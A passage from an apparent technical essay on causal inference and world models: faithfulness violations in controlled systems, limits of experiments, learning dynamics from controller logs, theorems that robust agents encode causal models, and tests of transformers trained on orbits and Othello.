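Boeken and colleagues extend the argument to models of any functional form, where no standard notion of volume exists. They show that an arbitrarily small change can make any unfaithful model faithful, while a small enough change never makes a faithful model unfaithful. Unfaithful models are therefore rare in a sense that doesn't depend on volume, but they warn that a set can be rare in one sense and large in the other.

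These theorems are correct, but they support faithfulness in practice only if real coefficients resemble random draws. People choose a heater's coefficients so that the weather will not affect the room's temperature. Boeken and colleagues themselves give a thermostat that offsets an open window as a realistic violation of faithfulness.

Such systems are also built outside engineering. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) discusses "Friedman's thermostat", named for Friedman's analogy between a thermostat and a central bank controlling the money supply. If a thermostat works well, the furnace runs harder when it is colder outside, and the indoor temperature is correlated with neither the furnace's output nor the outdoor temperature. The paper also describes a general who must send a one-bit message through two lieutenants, one of them a traitor.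 To send a 1, he gives them different bits and tosses a coin to decide who gets the 1. To send a 0, he can give them both the same bit, also chosen by a coin toss. Each lieutenant's bit is then independent of the message, although the message affects both bits and can be read from the pair.

Unlike the heater with an outdoor sensor, a feedback controller senses the room's own temperature, so it doesn't need an installer to pick the right setting. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulates a feedback controller in which the controlled quantity P is the sum of the controller's output O and an outside disturbance D. The controller measures only P, and changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between P and a target. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although neither directly affects the other.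 The output and the controlled quantity, which do directly affect each other, had a correlation of 0.002. The disturbance and the controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero in this simulation.

Kennaway varied the design of the controller and added delays and unmeasured disturbances, and the correlations still bore no resemblance to the causal links. This is a much stronger objection than the possibility of an accidental cancellation, because the zero correlations persist under small changes in the parameters.

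Standard methods exclude feedback loops, so one could object that a loop is no evidence against their assumption of faithfulness. Kennaway accepts the exclusion but argues that extending the methods to cover loops would not help. The data from each of his controllers are faithful to some causal graph, though never to the real one, so nothing in the data would lead a method that relies on faithfulness to reject the wrong graph. The heated room and the two lieutenants also show that a system can violate faithfulness by design without containing a loop.

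Blom (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, studies systems in which a lasting change produces only a temporary response. Examples include a filling bathtub, a viral infection and a network of chemical reactions. Data recorded after such a system has settled can mislead a causal discovery algorithm about the effects of interventions. Measurements taken during the temporary response contain more information, although Kennaway found violations of faithfulness even when disturbances were much faster than the controller.

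Controllers also complicate experiments. A candle next to a thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns the heating down. An experimenter who wants to set the room temperature must overpower the controller, which puts it in an abnormal state, or the controller will undo the change. Kennaway describes a way to use this resistance as evidence. If a disturbance that should change a quantity has little effect on it, the experimenter can suspect a controller and look for whatever changes in the opposite direction.

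### Near-cancellations in finite data

Even without a controller, a forecaster with limited data can choose the wrong graph when effects only nearly cancel. With the earlier heater that warms the room by 1.49 per unit, outdoor cold and room temperature have a correlation of about −0.011, so the distribution is faithful to the true graph. But a correlation estimated from n days is typically off by about 1/√n. The forecaster would need about 32,000 daily records, or almost 90 years of data, for the true correlation to be twice that error. With ten years of records, the forecaster would probably choose the rival graph and then be wrong about the heater's effect by the full 1.49 per unit.

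Uhler and colleagues measure how common such cases are. Their stricter condition, λ-strong-faithfulness, requires every correlation to exceed λ in size unless the graph forces it to be zero. This includes partial correlations, which remain after conditioning on other variables. The models that fail this condition form layers whose thickness depends on λ, instead of thin surfaces.

They generated random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, and drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. Nearly all of these models failed the condition at λ = 0.1, about 90% at λ = 0.01, and about 70% at λ = 0.001. By the 1/√n rule, a correlation of 0.001 is about the size of the typical error in a sample of a million.

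The shares are so high because there are so many chances to fail. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 correlations. The shape of the graph matters too. Uhler and colleagues prove that the share of failures is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^k, where k depends on the type of graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give the following lower bounds:

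| Graph on ten variables | k | Smallest possible share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | 9 | 9% |
| Single ring of connections, without feedback | 46 | 37% |
| One cause that affects a single outcome through eight intermediate variables | 1,032 | over 99.9% |

Strong effects can be at risk too. Uhler and colleagues tested this by repeating the simulations with every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size. Setting these minimums greatly reduced failures in trees, where a correlation can only be small if some effect along the path is small. It made hardly any difference to the graphs with eight intermediate variables, because large effects along different paths can still cancel.

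The exact percentages depend on the uniform distribution of coefficients. Failures would be even more common if more coefficients were near zero, and rarer if more were near −1 or 1. A model counts as a failure if just one of its correlations is too small, even though a learner might still get most of the graph right. But the share of failures fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the correlations that a standard discovery algorithm needs, which are those between directly connected variables, with limited conditioning sets. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (October 2026) still cites these findings against the view that violations are negligible.

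### What experiments can settle

If the forecaster knows that all effects are linear, experiments on one variable at a time are enough to work out the causal effects in the heated room. Making it one unit colder outside raises the heater's output by 2 and leaves the room temperature unchanged. Turning the heater up by one unit warms the room by 1.5. The extra heating therefore warms the room by 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the cold must have a direct effect of −3 to cancel it.

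In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) cites a general theorem he proved with two colleagues. According to the theorem, a set of single-variable experiments identifies the causal graph of a linear model even with hidden common causes, feedback loops and violations of faithfulness.

His paper drops the assumption of linearity. He assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no loops, but allows hidden common causes, and proves that in the worst case it takes n experiments to discover the graph on n variables. Many of these experiments must manipulate several variables at once. For any n, at least two graphs imply the same independences in every experiment that manipulates n − 2 or fewer variables, so telling them apart requires manipulating all the variables but one.

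One such pair of graphs has three variables. Both graphs contain the chain x → y → z, a hidden factor that affects x and z, and another that affects y and z, but only one graph also has an arrow from x to z. Manipulating x alone cannot isolate that arrow, because x also affects z through y. Manipulating y alone leaves the hidden link between x and z in place, and manipulating z cuts the arrow. If a researcher sets x and y together, however, z depends on x only if the arrow exists. This pair is a counterexample to the conjecture mentioned earlier that one single-variable experiment per variable would be enough when there are hidden common causes.

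These results concern tests of independence, and a researcher might learn more from the exact probabilities. Eberhardt therefore chooses probabilities for the two graphs so that they predict identical distributions under passive observation and every single-variable experiment. Their predictions differ only in the joint experiment on x and y. If the researcher sets x to 0 and y to 1, z equals 1 in 77.75% of cases with the additional arrow and 80% without it. Eberhardt conjectures, but does not prove, that such pairs exist for any number of variables.

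He also gives the graph with the additional arrow a different set of probabilities, under which no experiment on x, y and z can distinguish it from the graph without the arrow. When y equals 1, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the probability of z in some hidden conditions and lowers it in others, but the average stays at 80%. A researcher could find the arrow only by also controlling the hidden factors. Faithfulness fails in the joint experiment on x and y, even though only one causal path from x to z is left. The two models become incompatible only when someone can also set the hidden factors.

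Eberhardt does not know how common such cases are and says they may be quite rare. His proofs show that experiments cannot always identify a causal graph without further assumptions about its mechanisms.

### Learning from a controller's logs

In robotics, a world model usually predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Developers often train these models on logs from a controller that was already running. Training on such logs creates a problem that knowing the order of events does not solve.

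Let z now stand for how far the room is below its target temperature, and a for the heater's output. Suppose the next gap is

z′ = Az + Ba

where A is the share of the gap that would remain without heating and B is the effect of the heater. If the controller always sets a = Kz, then z′ = (A + BK)z. The logs determine the sum A + BK, but not A or B. With K = 0.6, three very different models all predict that 80% of the gap will remain:

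| Model | Next gap when z = 1 and a = 0.6, as in the logs | Next gap with the heater off (a = 0) | Next gap with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A = 0.8, B = 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A = 1.1, B = −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the model with B = 0.5, heating makes the room colder. In the model with B = 0, heating has no effect and the gap closes by itself. In the model with B = −0.5, heating warms the room, and without it the gap would grow. Any other value of B also fits if A = 0.8 − 0.6B.

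The choice matters when someone uses the model to plan. To close a gap of 1 in one step, a planner that assumes B = 0.5 would set a = −1, cooling the room. If the true value is B = −0.5, this would widen the gap to 1.6.

This also violates faithfulness, but through a deterministic rule instead of a cancellation. Once z is known, a never varies, so a is independent of the next state given the current one even if the heater works. In the earlier example, the noise e₁ made the heater run harder on some days than on others with the same weather. That variation allowed someone who knew the order of events to find the coefficients −3 and 1.5. Without it, they could have learned from the daily records only that the two effects add up to zero.

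### How much exploration is enough?

A developer can solve this problem by adding random variation, known as exploration noise, to the controller's actions. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) work out when this is enough for a system that must also learn what the state is. The learner sees only an observation, which is an unknown, invertible, nonlinear function of the state z. An encoder turns each observation into a representation, and a predictor forecasts the next representation from the current one and the action. Training minimises the squared error of this forecast. The representations must follow a standard normal distribution, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same representation.

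Zhang and colleagues prove that if two conditions both hold, the best possible encoder and predictor recover the state and the effects of all actions. The recovered state may be a rotated or reflected version of the true one, which is a harmless change of coordinates.

The current state and action can predict some share of the variance in each direction of the state. One condition on the representation is that the share for the least predictable direction must exceed the square of the share for the most predictable one. For example, if the most predictable direction has a share of 60%, curved functions of the state can have a share of at most 36%. If the least predictable direction has a share of 50%, the encoder does best to keep it. If its share is only 30%, the encoder may reduce its error by replacing it with a curved function of another direction.

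The other condition is that the actions must still vary in every direction in any given state. The controller that always sets a = Kz violates it, and any amount of independent exploration noise in every direction satisfies it.

In practice, though, learners do not reach the best possible solution, and Zhang and colleagues show that small errors can matter a great deal. Suppose a model overstates the effect of an action by D and misjudges the effect of the state by just enough to cancel that error whenever the controller takes its usual action. Its prediction is then off by D times the action's deviation from the usual one. If the exploration noise has standard deviation σ, the mean squared error on the logs rises by δ = D²σ². If an experimenter's actions deviate from the usual ones with standard deviation 1, the increase is D², which equals δ/σ².

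With σ = 0.1, the error is therefore 100 times as large under the experimenter's actions as in the logs. Zhang and colleagues call the larger error "counterfactual error", although it concerns interventions. They prove that a predictor with this error exists for any δ, but others with the same accuracy on the logs may do better. When σ = 0, a predictor can match the logs perfectly and still be wrong about other actions.

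Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks on simulated systems with two-dimensional states and actions. They used four functions to turn the states into observations: a spiral, a parabola, a sine curve and a more complicated wave. For each function, they trained five networks per setting, each on 100,000 transitions.

One experiment used fully random actions and varied how predictable the weaker direction of the state was. The networks recovered both the state and the dynamics better as that direction became more predictable. The error changed smoothly as the system crossed the theoretical threshold, which suggests that the condition on the representation is sufficient but not necessary.

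Another experiment varied σ from 0 to 1 while keeping the overall spread of the actions constant. Without exploration noise, the networks accurately predicted the results of the controller's own actions but made large errors on other actions, and did not recover A and B separately. More noise improved all of these results. The networks represented the state well at every noise level, so the errors came from what they had learned about the actions. The test actions had the same distribution throughout, so the experiment supports the predicted trend but does not test the exact factor 1/σ².

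These errors also affected planning. A planner used each network to compare 210 sequences of six actions and chose the one whose predicted endpoint was closest to a goal. The researchers then ran the chosen sequence in the true system without noise. At least one sequence could reach each of the 180 goals exactly, so a planner with a perfect model would have made no error. With little exploration noise, the chosen sequences often ended far from the goal. As exploration noise increased, the average distance from the goal fell sharply, almost to zero.

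The theory assumes unlimited data and covers only linear dynamics with normal noise, observations that reveal the whole state, and average outcomes. Zhang and colleagues name finite samples, nonlinear dynamics and partial observation as problems for future work. Even learning the state can depend on how the controller behaves. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) reports success on a simulated system called Reacher with random exploration but not with a goal-directed controller.

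Variation in the actions is also not enough to reveal their effects if it has a hidden cause. Suppose the records of the heated room omitted the weather. The heater's output would still vary from day to day, but it would be highest on the coldest days. Fitting room temperature to heater output alone would give a rise of 0.3 per unit, a fifth of the true effect. A world model can learn the wrong effect in the same way when a sensor is unrecorded, as in the earlier example of the doctor's unrecorded test results.

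Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, set conditions much like Kori and Russo's for learning from logs, and argue that these conditions often fail for models trained on videos of people. The videos contain no record of the actions, so another model has to infer them, and the world model learns its mistakes as if they were real causes and effects. Where the conditions fail, Yu and colleagues want evaluators to carry out different actions from the same starting point and compare the results with the model's predictions.

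## Agents that adapt to every change in their environment

A model learned from a controller's logs can fail when someone takes an unusual action. An agent that kept making good decisions however its environment changed would need to know more than the logs contain. The theorems in *Robust agents learn causal world models* imply that such an agent must have learned a causal model. They are the strongest theoretical reason to expect capable systems to have correct causal models, but they assume a great deal about what the agent can do.

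### Regret and local interventions

Suppose a delivery firm works for the shop from the earlier example. Each week, before it knows whether the shop will advertise or have high sales, the firm decides whether to hire an extra driver. The driver earns the firm 2 units of profit if sales are high and costs it 1 unit if they are low. Sales are high in half of all weeks, so hiring earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units on average, and not hiring earns nothing. If profit is the firm's utility, never hiring has a regret, or shortfall from the best possible policy, of 0.5.

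Richens and Everitt model changes in the environment as local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount, or swapping yes and no. Such rules make sense whatever the causal graph is, whereas a rule that set advertising according to sales would create a loop if advertising also affected sales. A mixture of local interventions applies one of several at random, with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which mixture is in force but cannot retrain under the new conditions. An agent that had to work out the change for itself would need at least as much knowledge as this one.

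"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that, in almost all environments, an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. The theorem assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, and that the best policy depends on the environment's probabilities. The list of variables must include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them. An observer must know this list and the utility function to recover the graph.

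The exceptions are finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects only how widely another varies, while the agent's goal depends only on the average. Effects that cancel out, like those in the heated room, need not be an obstacle, because some of the shifts hold the heater constant while changing the weather.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

Suppose Vera is right that advertising raises the chance of high sales from 40% to 60%. An observer who knows the firm's profits, but not what causes sales, can discover this from the firm's hiring decisions.

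If someone switches advertising on every week, hiring earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If someone also forces sales to be low, hiring always loses 1. Now mix the two interventions, so that a share q of weeks have only the advertising and the rest have forced low sales as well. The firm knows q but not which kind of week is coming. Hiring then earns

0.8q − (1 − q) = 1.8q − 1

An optimal firm hires when q is above 5/9 and not when q is below it. The observer varies q to find where the firm switches. Hiring earns nothing on average at that point, so hiring with advertising alone must earn an average of (1 − q)/q = 0.8. If p is the chance of high sales, then 2p − (1 − p) = 0.8, and p = 0.6.

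The observer then repeats the test with advertising switched off.

| Test | Firm switches at, if Vera is right | Firm switches at, if Tom is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising on | q = 5/9 | q = 2/3 |
| Advertising off | q = 5/6 | q = 2/3 |

If Vera is right, the two tests give chances of 60% and 40%, so advertising affects sales. If Tom is right, both give 50%.

The example also shows why the theorem covers only variables upstream of the utility. On Tom's account, advertising affects neither sales nor the firm's profit. An observer could learn this from an optimal firm's decisions, but not how sales affect advertising, and the firm could be wrong about that without losing money. A variable that the agent only observes also counts as upstream, because it affects the utility through the decision. In a similar example by Richens and Everitt, the utility depends on both variables, so the observer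 can measure effects in both directions.

In larger graphs, the observer works backwards from the utility. After finding how the utility's direct causes affect it, the observer uses the same method to measure what affects those causes, holding other variables fixed, and continues this way up each path.

### Agents that make some mistakes

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt prove a second theorem for agents whose regret stays below a bound δ under every mixture. For small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows with weak effects, but it contains no false arrows.

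If the firm's regret can reach 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.53 and q = 0.58 with advertising on, so the observer would estimate the chance of high sales at somewhere between 57% and 63%. If regret can reach 0.1, the firm could switch at q = 0.61 whether Vera or Tom is right. The observer could then no longer rely on the test with advertising on to tell which of them is right, but could still use the test with advertising off.

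Conversely, a third theorem shows that someone with a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε can compute policies whose regret grows only in proportion to ε. An accurate causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts.

Richens and Everitt also tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision, two hidden yes-or-no variables joined by an arrow in a random direction, random probabilities and a random utility function. The simulated agent chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one stayed within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure still found the arrow's direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Errors appeared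 to grow less than proportionally with regret.

These simulated agents made random mistakes, which is a favourable case. A firm that followed Tom's model when Vera was right would make consistent mistakes. It would switch at q = 2/3 in both tests, and the observer would conclude that advertising has no effect. Yet the firm's regret would never exceed 0.2, which is 40% of the 0.5 gap between its two options before any shift. A moderate bound on regret can therefore be compatible with a wrong causal graph.

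### Why this does not contradict Markov equivalence

Markov equivalence and the causal hierarchy theorem limit what passive data can reveal, but Richens and Everitt start from much stronger evidence. The best decision under a mixture of interventions depends on what those interventions do, so a record of good decisions under many mixtures contains information about their effects. Surprisingly, the responses of a single variable, the agent's decision, are enough to answer every interventional question about the variables upstream of the utility.

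Accuracy on one distribution provides no such evidence. A firm that followed Vera and a firm that followed Tom would both hire every week under the shop's usual conditions and earn the same profit. With advertising on, they would make different hiring decisions only when q was between 5/9 and 2/3.

The theorem does not explain how an agent could acquire the causal knowledge it needs. Suppose a classifier is trained only on pairs of symptoms and diagnoses, and the disease causes the symptoms. The pairs are consistent with a causal arrow in either direction, so without further assumptions no training method can guarantee low regret after interventions on both variables. Symptoms recorded after a shift could help, even without diagnoses. If an intervention on the disease changes how common the symptoms are, the arrow must run from disease to symptoms. Richens and Everitt therefore see a hidden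 causal discovery problem in adapting to new conditions. A classifier that solves this problem must use causal information beyond what its accuracy on the original pairs provides.

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents whose actions affect the environment must also learn its causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts. The paper's examples include an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms products.

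### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* asks what an agent must know if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. A goal here is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the current state.

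Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of attempts. An observer tells a robot to try the door 100 times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot commits to one of these with its first action. A perfect robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches 70, which tells the observer roughly how often the door opens. For an imperfect agent, the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

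√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the opening commitment counts as one, so n = 201. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 4.8 percentage points.

Longer goals require a more accurate model. An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no model, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues recovered models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered models still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

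The recovered model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, but leaves out part of the causal structure. If each state consists of two variables measured at the same time, such as a week's advertising and its sales, the transition probabilities almost always fit an arrow in either direction. Two agents could therefore perform perfectly on every goal and still have Vera's and Tom's incompatible graphs. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

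*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent allowed a larger δ could choose between the two options by coin toss every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, the observer could offer the robot a choice between the door opening on each of the next r attempts and the door staying shut on the next attempt. A perfect robot would choose the openings for r = 3, since 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 is more than 0.3, but not for r = 4, since 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. These two choices place the probability of the door opening between 68% and 72%.

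The theorem also holds for agents that cannot see the full state, even if all states look the same to them. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no time limit, so the agent can do no better than wander at random after its first choice, and only that choice requires knowledge of the environment. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden dynamics, and a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. This extension is therefore weak evidence about agents that pursue ordinary goals with a limited view.

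*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to have low regret only on average over a set of tests, and allows it to choose randomly. When the agent sees the full state, an observer can recover approximate transition probabilities, but still not the causal arrows between simultaneous variables or the answers to counterfactual questions.

Even perfect decisions can be consistent with very different models when the view of the environment is limited. An agent that must bet for or against an event will bet for it whether its probability is 60% or 90%. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet in every possible test. An observer has to offer finer choices to recover the probabilities. For instance, an agent that prefers a bet on the event to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning must consider the event more than 80% likely.

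### Does the agent itself contain the model?

One could object that all these models appear only in the observer's calculations. The delivery firm might look up each decision in a table, like the tic-tac-toe program described earlier, and the observer would still recover Vera's graph. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

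The objection is correct, but a table quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two. Twenty such variables allow 4²⁰ combinations, which is more than a trillion, not counting mixtures of interventions. A system that chose well in all these cases would have to compute its decisions from something much more compact. A causal model would work, but so might a calculation whose intermediate quantities do not correspond to the individual variables.

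Nayebi examines the agent's internals more directly by asking what its memory must distinguish. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. An agent that can tell the histories apart can win 75% of its bets on the event. If its memory treats them as the same, it will win only half on average, a third less than it could. Low regret therefore rules out memories that merge such histories. But this holds only for distinctions that improve performance on the tests, and it doesn't determine how the memory encodes them.

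An agent may represent its environment accurately but plan badly, so its behaviour will show less than it knows. Richens and colleagues point out that studying a network's activations might reveal such knowledge when their own procedure does not. An agent may also plan well using a false model. If its behaviour is close to optimal according to that model, the procedure recovers the false model instead of the true dynamics.

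### Robustness to some shifts but not others

A more practical objection is that no real system is robust to every shift. The theorems of Richens and Everitt assume that an agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove how large a part. Some changes, such as the arrival of a new variable or a change in which cases reach the agent, are also not naturally described as interventions.

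The requirement for goals is equally demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy always takes the same action for a given state and goal but is not optimal, then for any rate below 100%, there is a sufficiently long goal at which the policy fails more often than that. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, a policy that succeeds 99% as often as the best one at a single step succeeds less than 1% as often at a goal that requires 500 such steps.

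They also prove that the behaviour of an agent that is not competent enough can fit a false model. Suppose the best agent would achieve each of a set of ten-step goals 80% of the time, and this agent achieves them less than 40% of the time. There is then a different environment in which the same policy succeeds at least 90% as often as the best policy there. At least one transition probability in that environment differs from the true value by more than 1.6 percentage points. This guaranteed minimum is small, but the actual difference may be larger. An observer who assumed that the agent was competent could therefore accept a false model of the environment.

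Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. They give the agent goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether its choices are consistent with a low failure rate. If they are, the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

When δ is very small, this bound shrinks as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of the earlier bound. In one comparison at n = 100, the new bound was 0.67% and the earlier one 5.31%. However, the check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it can test an agent's knowledge of a known environment but can't help us learn about an unknown one from the agent.

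In one experiment, agents learned from a limited number of random steps through an environment with 20 states. Errors for certified transitions fell as the goals became longer, while errors for uncertified ones stayed high. Another experiment used a maze with 625 cells. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the agent's beliefs regarding uncertified transitions in general, because poor behaviour could come from a false model or from bad planning with a correct one.

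Robustness to many shifts is also weak evidence that an agent has the right causal model if rival models lead to the same decisions under those shifts. Suppose a tester switches advertising on and tries every value of q in steps of 0.25. A firm that followed Vera and one that followed Tom would make the same decision each time, because their decisions differ only when q is between 5/9 and 2/3, and the tester tries no value in that range. A test at q = 0.6 would distinguish them.

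## Transformers trained on planetary orbits

Newton's and Kepler's accounts predict the same path for a planet that orbits its star undisturbed, so observing that path gives no reason to prefer one account to the other. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict such paths and then tried to find out which account, if either, the networks had learned. Orbits suit this question well because we know the true mechanism and exactly where the two accounts' predictions would differ.

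### Two models of one orbit

Kepler found in the 17th century that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If r is the planet's distance from the sun and θ is its angle from the point of closest approach, then

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

Here a is half the length of the ellipse, and e is its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. A forecaster can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and predict that the planet will continue along it at the speed Kepler's other laws give.

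Newton's law gives the planet's acceleration towards the sun at each moment as GM/r², where G is a constant, M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's distance from the sun. A forecaster who knows the planet's position and velocity can compute this acceleration, use it to move the planet forward a short step, and repeat. For a single planet and its sun, the resulting path is Kepler's ellipse, so the two forecasters are equally accurate.

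But their causal graphs differ. For Newton, each state of the planet causes the next, as in the chain from exercise to mood. For someone who only continues ellipses, the ellipse is a common cause of all the positions, as in the fork. Pushing the planet should change its later positions if the graph is a chain, but not if it is a fork.

Suppose a planet circles a star like the sun once a year, at a distance of one astronomical unit (AU), which is the earth's distance from the sun. The forecasters would make these predictions after a sudden change:

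| Change | Newton's law | Continuing the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| None | Circle at 1 AU, 1 year | Circle at 1 AU, 1 year |
| A push makes the planet 20% faster | Ellipse from 1 to 2.6 AU, 2.4 years | Circle at 1 AU, 1 year |
| The star's mass doubles | Ellipse from 0.33 to 1 AU, 141 days | Circle at 1 AU, 1 year |
| The star's mass halves | The planet escapes for good | Circle at 1 AU, 1 year |

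Adding a heavy third body would also make the two forecasters' predictions differ. Newton's forecaster would add the body's pull to the star's and predict a path that is no longer an exact ellipse. After any of these changes, the other forecaster would need to see several new positions before it could fit a new curve.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads and predicts. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could predict the next position much as a language model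 predicts the next word.

Vafa and colleagues computed each planet's path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, and left out the planets' pull on each other. The star's mass varied between solar systems but stayed constant within each system. The training data therefore contained no event that would favour Newton's model over Kepler's.

The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

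To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner that has seen only a few examples of a new task has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in some ways and not others. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two orbits alike when their Newtonian states are alike. The test has five steps:

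1. Write down the state that matters according to the proposed world model. For Newton, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, in which the right answer is a random linear function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task, which means training it a little further.
4. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs, and measure how similar their answers are for each pair of inputs.
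5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input, and compare the results.

For two inputs x and x′, the measure of similarity is

I(x, x′) = −(average over the tasks of (m(x) − m(x′))²)

where m is the copy trained on a given task. The test does not ask whether each answer is correct, since 100 examples may allow several reasonable extrapolations. It asks whether the network's similarities match the oracle's. They matched poorly: the network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

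Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. When they gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data. The formula could use the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r. In the correct formula, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

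The search returned a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One sample gave cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another gave sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). With an oracle that looked up the most similar known states, the search returned the correct law all five times. The failure persisted when the researchers trained a new network on simpler systems, each with two bodies of similar mass.

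Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but the results are better evidence that it had no usable law of gravity after fine-tuning than that it had five. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned network on different sets of points. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search will still return whichever formula happens to fit a sample best.

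### States that allow the same next move

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network, including a transformer, on two worlds whose states are easier to list. The first is a row of up to five positions. The network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay) and predicts the next one. Vafa compares this world to a frog jumping between lily pads in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* The second world is Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares.

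For the inductive bias probe, the researchers assigned each state a 0 or a 1 at random. One score measures whether the fine-tuned copies give the same answer for two histories that end in the same state, and the other whether they distinguish histories that end in different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

The transformer's preferred next move in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. With five lily pads, its preferred move was always legal, and it scored 0.48 and 0.68. (Legality is an easy test here, since a network that always answered "stay" would pass it.)

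Many of the errors came from states that allow the same next moves. A frog on any of the three middle pads can jump left, jump right or stay, and two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at telling Othello boards apart when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they were not. All five types of network showed such a gap in both worlds. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real one.

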